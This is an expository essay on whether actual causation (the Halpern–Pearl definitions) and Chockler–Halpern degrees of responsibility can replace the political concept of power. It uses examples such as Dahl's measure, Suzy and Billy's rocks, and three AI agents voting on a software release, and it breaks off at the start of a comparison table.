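# Actual causation and degrees of responsibility as replacements for the concept of power

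## Power statements as causal statements

In political science and social theory, power is what an agent can bring about or prevent, whether or not it does so. Causation, which concerns what made something happen, is usually treated as a separate subject. But Thomas Hobbes and later writers, including several leading political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, thought the two were very close, and some thought that statements about power are statements about causes. On that reading, "the president has power over tax policy" means that the president causes, or can cause, taxes to go up or down. Since 2001, computer scientists have developed exact definitions of when one event caused another and of how responsible each of several agents was for an outcome. If the causal reading is right, these definitions should be able to replace the concept of power, including for AI agents that act together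 and leave records of what they did.

Some of the appeal of treating power statements as causal statements comes from discontent with the word "power". In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl mentioned the suspicion that a thing with so many labels in so many cultures is probably many things, which would make the whole study of power a "bottomless swamp". In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), Riker compared five formal definitions, found at least four distinct meanings among them, and said his first impulse was to banish the concept.

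Critics have also long complained that powers explain nothing. Saying that opium has a "dormitive power" only repeats that it puts people to sleep. The political philosopher Peter Morriss made the same point about social power. Menge (2018) replies in *The role of power in social explanation* that a power rests on a causal base, and that this base does explain. A boss can threaten to fire people because the payroll office will stop paying them and security will keep them out of the building. This reply seems fair, but it means that the causes provide most of the explanation, which supports those who want to replace the concept of power. People also often ask who has power because they want to know whom to hold to account, and answering that soon requires asking who caused what.

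### Dahl's measure

Dahl began with the idea that A has power over B so far as A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, and sees them do it, has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic down a side street when it would have gone straight ahead does have power. Dahl turned the contrast into a number. Let p1 be the probability that B does x if A does w, and p2 the probability that B does x if A does not do w. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and by that means, is

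M = p1 − p2.

Dahl's measure of power, M (for the German *Macht*), is the difference an action makes to the probability of a response. If the Senate votes for higher taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and with probability 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

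M ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that the response is statistically independent of the act, and a negative value is what Dahl called negative power, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably leads the boy to go swimming instead. The formula does not include A's intent, and Dahl explicitly says that M is independent of it. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, thinks that the word "get" in Dahl's verbal definition implies purpose, and in ordinary English it probably does.

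Dahl's measure M can rank agents only after someone has decided that their cases are comparable. For example, a professor can get ten students to take an examination they would rather skip, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought that the question of which has more power had no answer, because no sensible scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability.

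Dahl also said he would avoid the question of whether power is the same thing as cause. He probably did not manage to, as his own best problem case shows. With James March and David Nasatir, he had ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had recorded what each senator did before each vote, so they treated his vote as a sign of what he had done, and compared how often bills passed when he voted for them with how often they passed when he voted against them. The problem case is a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails, so he ranks at the top despite influencing no one. Dahl's remedy was to count such a senator as having done nothing. This is sensible, but applying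 it requires knowing which way the influence ran, a causal fact that one cannot determine from the frequencies alone.

Others used causal language explicitly. Herbert Simon proposed replacing "A has power over B" with "A's behaviour causes B's behaviour". March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, drew on Simon's analysis of the causal relation and warned that, as in the chameleon example, the premiers of Hungary and Romania might act in parallel without either influencing the other. Riker defined power as "potential cause".

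### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The word "potential" in Riker's formula matters a good deal. Suppose that Congress has just raised taxes after a televised appeal by the president, who then signed the bill. Someone might say any of the following:

- The president's appeal caused this tax increase.
- Appeals of this kind tend to cause tax increases.
- The president could cause a tax increase.
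- The president could have prevented this tax increase.

The claim that the appeal caused this increase is about an actual cause, a particular event that caused a particular outcome. It requires that the appeal took place, and its truth depends on what happened on this occasion. The claim about what appeals tend to do is general, and M measures something close to that tendency. The general claim can be true even if this appeal had no effect because the votes were already there. A president who never makes a televised appeal may still be able to cause a tax increase. A president who signed the bill may have been able to stop it with a veto that Congress lacked the votes to override.

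A person may be able to block a proposal without being able to pass one alone. Each member of a committee that acts only by unanimous vote is in this position.

A power statement is about what an agent could bring about or prevent. Menge treats it as settled that someone can have power without exercising it, and Riker likewise distinguishes power, the ability to exercise influence, from cause, the actual exercise of it. So a finding that A caused something is at most evidence that A has power, and sometimes poor evidence. Menge imagines a boss whose staff agree to work late only when they happen to be in a generous mood. On those evenings her request may well cause them to stay, but few people would say that she has power over their hours.

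The tendency claim comes closer to describing what the professor is able to do, but it covers only one means at a time. His M over Jones is 0 for the polite request and 0.98 for the threat. To get from M to his ability, one has to compare all the acts open to him and take the most effective. Riker reports that the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright included this step when he defined the power of one person over another as the maximum strength of any act that the first can perform at the time.

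Even this formula leaves out an agent who need not act. If senators drop a tax bill because they expect a veto, there is no act by the president to put into the formula. Baldwin recounts that Dahl rewrote his definition in 1976 to start from A's preferences instead of A's acts, partly to cover such cases. Whether any such revision can reduce power to causation remains in dispute. Guzzini (2017), for example, argues in *Power and cause* that several causal paths can lead to the same outcome and have radically different implications for who held the power.

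### Causal models and the but-for test

A causal model lets us answer "what if" questions without relying on intuition each time. It consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value. Simon had a causal chain of this kind in mind when he wrote that bad weather makes for a small wheat crop, which raises the price. Riker rightly objected that the chain leaves out demand, which also affects the price. Adding demand to the model as a variable answers the objection.

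So let the weather W be 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is good, and let demand D be 1 if it holds steady and 0 if it collapses. These two are outside factors, and the model does not explain them. Let the crop S be 1 if it is small, and let P be 1 if the price rises. (The equations are an illustration, simpler than anything Simon would have used.)

S = W

P = 1 if S = 1 and D = 1, and otherwise P = 0

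A context assigns a value to each outside factor. In the context of bad weather and steady demand (W = 1, D = 1), the equations give a small crop and a higher price. If demand collapses instead, the crop is still small but the price does not rise. As long as no variable depends on itself through the others, each context determines exactly one value for every variable.

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation and the context unchanged. Suppose that in the first context someone makes up the crop shortfall from a public store, so that S = 0 whatever the weather. The price then does not rise, but the weather is still bad, because in the model the weather does not depend on the crop. Someone who observes a full crop may infer that the weather was good, but not if they produced it by intervening.

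The chameleon's equation makes his vote a copy of the majority's. If an intervention reverses his vote, the majority's votes don't change, so the outcome doesn't change either, apart from any effect of his own single vote. His M is therefore 0, as it should be, if p1 and p2 are the probabilities after an intervention sets A's act. Riker described a popular notion of cause, which he called a recipe, in which A causes B if one can make B occur by making A occur. Interventions keep the recipe's practical sense, and the equations include the background conditions that Riker complained it left out.

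The oldest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the cause. Formally, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y in a given context if both hold there and an intervention setting X to some other value in the same context would have made Y differ from y. In the wheat model, with bad weather and steady demand, the small crop and the weather are both but-for causes of the price rise. Lawyers use this test daily. It is the necessity part of the stricter notion that Riker preferred for science, on which a cause must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect.

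The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where more happened than was needed for the outcome. If two people each set fire to a house, and either fire alone would have burned it down, neither fire is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned down without it. Yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody burned the house down.

### Three reviewers and a release

The same thing happens in ordinary voting, and a small constructed example will do for the rest of the argument. Three AI agents, A, B and C, review a software release. Each approves (1) or rejects (0), and the release goes out if at least two approve:

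R = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and otherwise R = 0

The outside factors are whatever determines each agent's verdict, such as its instructions and the test results it read. No agent sees another's verdict. In the actual context, all three agents approve, so the sum is 3 and R = 1.

A's approval is not a but-for cause of the release. If an intervention sets A to 0, B and C still approve, the sum is 2, and the release goes out. The same holds for B and for C, so by the but-for test nobody caused the release. Had C rejected, the sum would have been 2, and a change by either A or B would have stopped the release, so both would have passed the test. C's extra approval therefore stops A and B from counting as causes, although neither of them did anything differently. Any two approvals taken together do pass, since changing both would have blocked the release. But there are three such pairs and no reason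 to prefer one, so this doesn't settle whether A in particular was a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition of actual cause to deal with cases like this one.

Dahl's measure, M, was made for one person's power over another. Between these reviewers it is 0, because none of them affects what another does. When M is applied to the outcome instead, it depends on how the others are likely to vote. Suppose that B and C each approve nine releases in ten, independently. If A approves, the release needs at least one of them and goes out with probability 0.99. If A rejects, it needs both and goes out with probability 0.81. A's M is the difference, 0.18. If B and C were certain to approve, M would be 0, in agreement with the but-for test. The two can differ because the but-for test is applied only to the context that occurred, while M averages over contexts that might have occurred.

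Given what B and C did, A could not have prevented the release. But under the rule, before anyone knew how B and C would vote, A's vote would have decided the matter whenever the other two split. Both statements are correct, and someone who asks how much power A has may want either one. A better definition of cause should correct the verdict that nobody caused the release, and a score based on that definition can measure how large each agent's part was. It remains an open question whether scores for causing events can tell us everything we wanted to know when we asked who has power.

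## When one event caused another: the Halpern–Pearl definition

Under the but-for test, nobody caused the release. Halpern and Pearl apply the same test under a contingency, in which some of the other variables are set to chosen values. If C had rejected, the release would have depended on A's approval, which is enough to make that approval a cause under their approach. The hard part is deciding which contingencies to permit, because if the other variables can be set in any way, far too many events would be causes.

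Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, published the first version of their definition in 2001. They revised it in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. All three versions have three clauses and differ only in the second. Given a causal model and a context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

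- AC1: X = x and φ both happened in that context.
- AC2: φ depends on X = x under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it would do.

X may be one variable or several, so a cause can be a combination such as "A approved and B approved". Under AC1, an approval that nobody gave can't have caused a release. AC3 removes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

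### The 2001 version and the two rocks

Write [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ for "φ does not happen after an intervention that sets X to x′ and W to w". The 2001 version of AC2 divides the variables of the model, apart from the outside factors, into two groups. Z contains X and, roughly, the chain of events that leads from X to the outcome. W contains everything else. The clause then has two parts:

AC2(a): for some values x′ and w, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

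AC2(b): for every subset Z′ of Z, [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, where z stands for the actual values.

AC2(a) is the but-for test with W set to w. AC2(b) requires that the outcome happen under the same contingency when X is back at its actual value, even if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

The standard example, a case of preemption, shows why both parts matter. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not. Yet Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, because without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

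A crude model of the case has three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with one equation:

BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1, and otherwise BS = 0

If we put BT in W and set it to 0, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so AC2(a) holds. It shatters when she throws, so AC2(b) also holds, and her throw is a cause. But the equation is symmetric, so the same steps with the names exchanged make Billy's throw a cause too. The crude model has the same form as the two house fires, where it seems right to blame both. It leaves out that Suzy's rock reached the bottle first, so no definition applied to it could distinguish the throws.

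Halpern and Pearl therefore added two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise BH = 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise BS = 0

In the actual context both throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To test Suzy's throw, we again put BT in W and set it to 0. Without her throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. With her throw, the bottle shatters, and resetting SH or BH to its actual value makes no difference, so her throw is a cause.

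To test Billy's throw, we put ST in W and set it to 0. Without his throw the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds. With his throw, BH becomes 1 and the bottle shatters. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is reset to its actual value of 0. In that case Suzy hasn't thrown, Billy's rock hasn't hit, and the bottle is whole, so AC2(b) fails. No other way of dividing the variables satisfies both conditions, so Billy's throw is not a cause, though it would be under AC2(a) alone.

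### What the later versions repaired

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun (L = 1) and a second man shoots it (S = 1), or if a third man loads and shoots a gun of his own (T = 1):

D = 1 if L = 1 and S = 1, or if T = 1, and otherwise D = 0

The first man loads the gun, the second never fires it, and the third shoots the prisoner. The 2001 version counts the loading as a cause of the death, although loading a gun that nobody fired surely did not cause it. In the contingency where the second man fires and the third does not (S = 1, T = 0), the prisoner dies if the first man loaded the gun and lives if he did not, and both parts of AC2 hold.

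The 2005 version keeps AC2(a) and makes AC2(b) stricter:

For every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

The outcome must now occur even if only part of the contingency comes about. Suppose that the third man holds his fire but the second man still does nothing, as he actually did. The prisoner then lives even though the first man loaded the gun, so the stricter clause fails and the loading is no longer a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that the change also gives more intuitive results in program verification, where engineers want to know what in the code made a program violate its specification.

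One of the later counterexamples, from Jonathan Livengood, concerns an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. On the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, all 17 supporters are causes of the victory, and the two people who voted against the winner are not. But if there is also a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, those two people become causes too. In the contingency where eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, the count is 9, 2 and 8. If one of the two people who voted against the winner also switched to the third candidate, there would be a tie for first place.

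Halpern traced such results to contingencies that never happened. When people argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, they point to what did happen, which is that her rock hit and his did not. The 2015 version accordingly lets one hold variables at their actual values but not move them anywhere else:

The 2015 version of AC2 requires that, for some set W of variables outside X and some value x′, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ holds, where w stands for the values that W actually had.

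This version needs no second part, because keeping X and W at their actual values changes nothing, and AC1 already guarantees that the outcome happens.

In the fuller model of the rock-throwing case, if we hold BH at 0, because Billy's rock did not in fact hit, and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy threw and her rock hit, so whichever facts we hold fixed, the bottle shatters whether or not he throws. In the prisoner's case, the third man's shot is a but-for cause. Loading the other gun is not a cause, because holding facts fixed never makes the death depend on it. Livengood's two opponents do not count as causes for the same reason.

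Suzy's throw is a cause here, although she could not have saved the bottle by not throwing. Her choice alone could never have produced a situation in which she doesn't throw and BH is 0, because Billy's rock would then have hit. So an event can be an actual cause of an outcome that the agent could not prevent. This verdict about the cause is correct, and it already distinguishes causing an outcome from having power over whether it happens.

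### The three reviewers again

In the reviewers' case, all three agents approved and the release needed two approvals. Under the 2001 version, we can test A's approval in the contingency where C rejects. If A also rejects, only B approves and there is no release. If A approves, there are two approvals and the release goes out, even if B or R is reset to its actual value. So A's approval is a cause of the release, and by symmetry so are B's and C's. The 2005 version gives the same result, because the release also goes out when C approves, as it actually did.

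Under the 2015 version, one can't suppose that C rejected. Holding B and C at their actual approvals only ensures that the release goes out, so A's approval alone is not a cause. A's and B's approvals together are a cause, because if both change, only C's approval is left and the release stops. Neither change would have been enough alone, so AC3 also holds. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. All three approvals together are not a cause, because changing two is enough to stop the release. Halpern calls each member of such a combination "part of a cause", and suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this technical sense.

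We don't need to choose between the three pairs, since A's approval belongs to two of them. Unlike the earlier versions, the 2015 version also distinguishes this case from one in which the rule required all three approvals. Under that rule, each approval would have been a but-for cause, and so a cause by itself on any version. Under majority rule with one more approval than needed, only pairs are causes, so we can tell from the size of the cause that no reviewer acting alone could have stopped this release and that any two could have. On the 2001 version, each approval is a cause in both cases, and telling the cases apart requires a further measure, the degree of responsibility.

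Halpern proved that every but-for cause is a cause on all three versions, and that every event that is part of a cause on the 2015 version is a cause by itself on the 2001 and 2005 versions. But a cause on the earlier versions need not be part of a cause on the 2015 version. In an example by the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The first switch matches neither of the others and seems irrelevant. But under the contingency in which the second switch is at 1, moving the first to 0 would turn the lamp off, so the first switch's position is a cause on the 2001 and 2005 versions. On the 2015 version it is neither a cause nor part of one. The 2015 version is the strictest of the three, and few people would want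 to keep the verdicts it drops in these examples.

### The cost of finding causes

One can work through the case of three reviewers by hand, but a record of many agents can require far more computation. Testing whether one event is a cause under the 2015 version may require trying every set of variables that could be held fixed. With thirty other variables, there are 2³⁰ such sets, or about a billion. Under the 2001 version, each variable can belong to Z, or to W with any of its values. If each of the thirty has two possible values, there are 3³⁰ contingencies, or about 200 trillion, even before checking AC2(b).

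Clever algorithms can often avoid most of this work, but their power is limited in the worst case. For the 2001 version, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed that deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete in binary models, where every variable takes two values. This means that a proposed contingency is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds a suitable one quickly in every case. In general models the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and even checking a proposed contingency can require a second search as hard as the first, because AC2(b) covers every subset of Z. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that the 2005 version is harder still (complete for a class they named D₂ᵖ), and that binary models are no easier than others.

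Causation is easier to check under the 2015 version. For single events, the problem is NP-complete in general models. When the cause may be a combination of events, one must also check that no smaller combination would suffice. This makes the problem complete for D₁ᵖ, a class of problems that require showing both that one NP search succeeds and that another fails. These checks are still computationally demanding, so researchers have used SAT solvers, programs that look for ways of making a logical formula true. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms with adjustable precision.

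Writing down the model may be the greater obstacle. Fatemi and Gowda (2024) point out in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* that even a simple Atari game has nearly 30,000 variables at each time step, and that explaining why the player lost a point would require working out all the connections between them.

### Verdicts depend on the choice of variables

The two models of the rocks differ on whether Billy's throw was a cause, and critics regard this as a general weakness. In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour say such theories are meant to guide us in judging which events caused which when we know almost everything else, including how the events depend on one another. But people who agree on all of that may still model it with different variables, and so may reach different conclusions about what caused what.

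Suppose the release system logs how the reviewers reached a majority, with one variable for each possibility: only A and B approved, only A and C, only B and C, or all three. The release goes out if any of these variables is 1. In the actual context, "all three" is 1 and the others are 0. If "only B and C" is held at its actual value of 0 and A rejects, all four variables are 0 and the release stops. A's approval is now a cause by itself under the 2015 version, and so are the other two approvals. Halpern describes the same effect in a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match, and thinks the result is appropriate. Someone who includes such variables in the model cares how the outcome came about, and in this case all three reviewers approved the release.

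Now suppose instead that the system counts the approvals in order and stops at the second, so that it never reaches C's. Let K be 1 if C's approval gets counted:

K = 1 if C = 1 and A and B did not both approve, and otherwise K = 0

R = 1 if A and B both approve, or if K = 1 and at least one of A and B approves, and otherwise R = 0

C is now in Billy's position. If K is held at 0 and A rejects, the release stops, so A's approval is a cause, and B's is too. C's approval is not even part of a cause. In all three models of the release, the same three verdicts lead to the same result, so each reviewer could bring about or prevent the same things by voting. Yet C's approval is part of a cause in the first model, a cause in the second, and neither in the third. Under this definition, causation depends on the process by which votes become a release, but a reviewer's power over the release, in the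 sense of what its vote can achieve, does not.

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, defends the dependence on the model as a feature. The definition determines only whether A caused B in a given model, which leaves people to argue about which model best represents the relevant facts, and he thinks that is where the argument belongs. People argue this way all the time, he says, in court and elsewhere, and in most examples they agree on the model. A model without a variable for smoking can't show that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer, and the remedy is to add one. He treats the lamp similarly. Someone might say that it lights whenever some position has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this is equivalent to the original equation, but on this account the first switch does help, by staying out of position 0. Adding variables for the mechanism would show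 the difference.

This defence seems good where there is a fact about the process, such as whose rock hit the bottle or how far the count went. It is less convincing where the choice is only between descriptions. Whoever designs an agents' log chooses many of the variables, and may therefore influence who is judged to have caused what.

### Adding normality

Even in a well-chosen model, the definition sometimes gives counterintuitive results. Suppose an assassin has poison but changes his mind and leaves it out of the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because the victim would have needed it if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, the antidote alone is not a cause, but the antidote and the assassin's change of heart together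 are a cause, so the antidote is still part of one.

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed ranking situations by how normal they are. A contingency then counts only if the situation that reveals the dependence is at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation with poison in the coffee and no antidote does not meet this condition, so the antidote is no longer even part of a cause. The 2015 version still needs the ranking to handle another story, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions make the antidote a cause of survival, since one may hold the poisoning fixed and take the antidote away. The ranking rules out that situation because the assassin would not poison coffee that had no antidote in it.

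In a railway example, the verdict depends on both normality and the choice of variables. An engineer flips a switch, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has a single variable for the track, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, replaced that variable with two, one for whether each track is blocked. On the 2001 and 2005 versions the flip then becomes a cause, since it would have mattered if the left-hand track had been blocked. They answered that a blocked track is abnormal, which rules out that contingency. But Schumacher, a later critic, pointed out that if both tracks really are blocked, the flip becomes a cause of the train's *failure* to arrive. Normality can't rule this out, because the contingency that reveals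 it, an open track, is more normal than the facts. The 2015 version avoids both results without ranking contingencies by normality. But if the two variables instead record whether the train travelled on each track, the flip is a cause of the arrival on all three versions, and normality is needed again to avoid that result.

The ranking matches how people talk about causes, but someone has to add it to the equations by judging that poisoned coffee is abnormal, or that a reviewer's approval is routine and its veto exceptional. That judgement may draw on rules and expectations about how agents ought to behave, so two people who agree on every equation could disagree about the cause because they hold the agents to different standards. This is tolerable in a theory of how people assign causes, but more awkward in a measure meant to replace the contested notion of power with something exact.

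### Rival definitions

Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, counts three definitions by Judea Pearl, the first from his 2000 book *Causality*. An example involving a voting machine raised problems for that first definition and for a later one by the philosopher Ned Hall. On Hall's account, the contingency may not change any variable on the path from the cause to the outcome. Add to the reviewers' model a variable for the number of approvals, which is 3. The release depends on A's approval only if we suppose that another reviewer rejected, which lowers the count to 2. Hall's account rules this out, so once again none of the three approvals counts as a cause of the release. Halpern argues that the contingency need only leave the final outcome unchanged.

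Hitchcock's own definition, from 2001, is closer to Halpern's latest. It tests one causal path at a time and holds everything off that path at its actual value. This goes wrong when an event produces the effect along two paths at once, each sufficient on its own, because holding one path fixed hides the event's influence along the other. The event can then fail to count as a cause under Hitchcock's definition even though it is a but-for cause.

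In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Sander Beckers derived twelve definitions by combining different notions of sufficiency and dependence. He compared them with the Halpern–Pearl versions, mostly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples, and proposed one as better than all the others. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) lists his version of AC2 alongside the other three, but says that Halpern and Pearl's account is still the most influential and that new counterexamples and proposals keep appearing. It also mentions authors who have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several.

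Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, address a different difficulty, that many outcomes come about gradually. In their example, a reactor core heats up by 35 degrees a second after a pipe bursts, by 55 after the cooling system fails and by 100 after both, so it may pass a danger point while nobody is doing anything. They define the primary cause of such an outcome from the sequence of actions, and prove that this is equivalent to a modified but-for test in which one removes the cause together with certain other actions, in particular those it preempted. Fatemi and Gowda depart further from Halpern and Pearl. For them, a cause raises the lowest probability of the outcome that any future course of action could achieve. That lowest probability measures how far someone could still avert the outcome, which is very close to power, so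 an idea of power helps to define causation rather than the other way round.

Some hard cases have no agreed answer to test a definition against. Suppose two companies dump pollutant into a river, one 100 kilograms and the other 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, each company is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, while under the 2015 version the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the 2015 version. Under the earlier versions, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. If the larger could only have dumped 0 or 100, the smaller is not a cause. Legally, the smaller company would typically count as a contributing cause. Halpern says the right answer is unclear and suggests leaving the matter to measures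 of responsibility and blame.

He writes that ideally he would prove that one of the versions is right, but he knows of no convincing way to do that, and the most anyone can hope to show is that a definition is useful. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) suggests that the disagreement continues partly because an example chosen to favour one cause over another tends to favour one formalism as well. It proposes returning almost to the plain but-for test, in a richer language for describing actions.

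### The 2015 version without equations

Other recent work has made the 2015 version less dependent on its original setting. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) proves that it can be stated without interventions. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) simplify it: A caused B if both happened and, for some fact C, B would not have happened if A had not happened and C had still been true. In Suzy's case, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. In this form, the definition applies wherever "what if" questions have answers, including questions about what would have happened if an agent had believed something else.

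We still have to limit what may serve as C. For instance, the statement "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's rock missed" is true because Billy's missed. If we may hold that statement fixed in a causal model, Billy's throw becomes a cause again, because the statement remains true in a situation where both rocks miss. With no limit, everything that happened would be a cause of everything else.

Halpern and Pass also describe a case that bears directly on power. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because he could have prevented it by entering the right code, even though he had no idea what the code was. In the most restricted form of the new definition, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, so running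 away is a cause only if he knew the code. That seems better, but if the code has only one digit, Halpern and Pass think the old answer is arguably right and the new one wrong, presumably because he could at least have tried a few numbers.

Every version of AC2 contains the words "for some value x′", so any alternative in the model counts, however unlikely the agent was to find it. This is harmless for a reviewer with two buttons, but an AI agent that writes text could in principle have written any string, including one that would have prevented the accident. If the model listed all those strings as options, a great many of the agent's outputs would be causes of whatever went wrong. To avoid this, the modeller must first decide which alternatives were really open to the agent, which is already a judgement about what the agent had the power to do.

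## How responsible each agent was: Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all or nothing, even when everyone agrees on the model and on which alternatives were open to each agent. Under the 2001 version of the definition, if a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, just as each of his six voters would be if he won 6–5. Most people would say that a voter for the winner had more to do with the result in the close election. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) defined a numerical degree of responsibility that captures this difference.

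The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome φ is 0 if X = x is not an actual cause of φ. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change their values before φ depends on X = x. The changes have to form a contingency that the 2001 version permits. Such a contingency may also keep some variables at their actual values, and these add nothing to k.

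In the 11–0 election, five voters would have to switch sides, making the count 6–5, before any of the other six became pivotal. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 election it is 1/501. In the 6–5 election, everyone who voted for the winner is already pivotal, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0, because their votes did not cause the victory.

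When all three reviewers approve a release that needs two approvals, reviewer A becomes pivotal if one of the others rejects, so k is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2. If the rule had required all three approvals, each would score 1. If one approval had been enough, both of the others would have to reject before A's approval mattered, so each reviewer would score 1/3.

In cases like these, where only the votes matter, the denominator is the size of the smallest group, including the voter in question, that could have reversed the outcome by voting differently. Six voters could have reversed the 11–0 result, and two reviewers could have stopped the release. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score in the same way to measure how well a system tolerates faults. For example, a program might be required to eventually reach a state where some condition holds. If it passes through three such states,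 each scores 1/3, and the program still meets the requirement if the condition fails in any two of them. The score therefore gives some information about what groups could have prevented, and so about power.

### Suzy's two scores

The score does not match what anyone could have prevented in the case of Suzy and Billy, whose rocks raced to the bottle. In the crude model, which leaves out whose rock arrived first, Suzy's throw becomes pivotal after one change, Billy not throwing, so she scores 1/2. In the fuller model, her throw becomes pivotal once we hold BH, the variable for Billy's hit, at its actual value of 0. This requires no changes, so k is 0 and Suzy scores 1. Billy scores 0 in the fuller model because his throw was not a cause.

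Chockler and Halpern report both of Suzy's scores but are uneasy about the score of 1. It depends on a situation in which Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his rock misses, although the story says that his aim is perfect. If we rule this situation out as unreasonable, the only way left to make Suzy pivotal is to suppose that Billy does not throw, so her score is 1/2 in the fuller model too. They think this restriction captures something significant, presumably that Billy's readiness to break the bottle should matter when we assess Suzy.

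So a score of 1 does not show that an agent could have prevented the outcome. Suzy may score 1, the same as each winning voter in the 6–5 election, even though any one of those voters could have prevented the outcome and she could not.

Halpern later made the restriction part of the definition by applying the normality ranking to the score as well. This gives Suzy 1/2, but it can leave the reviewers with no responsibility. Suppose approval is routine and rejection exceptional. A situation in which both A and C reject is then less normal than what happened, so we may not use it, and A's approval is no longer a cause. The same holds for B's and C's approvals. Three agents that approve everything out of habit would each have degree of responsibility 0 for whatever they released, which is surely the wrong incentive for a system of review.

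### A score for the 2015 version

The 2015 version of the definition doesn't let a contingency change any variable, so there are no changes of the old kind to count. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a score that Halpern adapted to this version. An event that is not part of any cause scores 0. Otherwise it scores

1/m,

where m is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables that one has to hold fixed, and one chooses the cause and the fixed variables that make m smallest.

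For simple votes the two scores agree. In the 11–0 election, any six voters together are a cause and no variable is held fixed, so m is 6 and each voter scores 1/6. Any two reviewers together are a cause of the release, so each reviewer scores 1/2. For Suzy the scores can differ. In the fuller model her throw is a cause by itself, but only if we hold BH at 0. With one event and one fixed variable, m is 2 and she scores 1/2, whereas the 2004 score with no restriction on contingencies gives her 1. In the crude model the two throws together are the cause, so she also scores 1/2.

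The new score also moves less when someone models the release differently. Besides the model with votes only, the previous section considered a log that records how the majority came about, and a count that stops at the second approval and so never reaches C's. Working out both scores for all three models, and allowing every contingency that the definitions permit, gives the following:

| Model of the release | 2004 score for A, B, C | 2015 score for A, B, C |
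|---|---|---|
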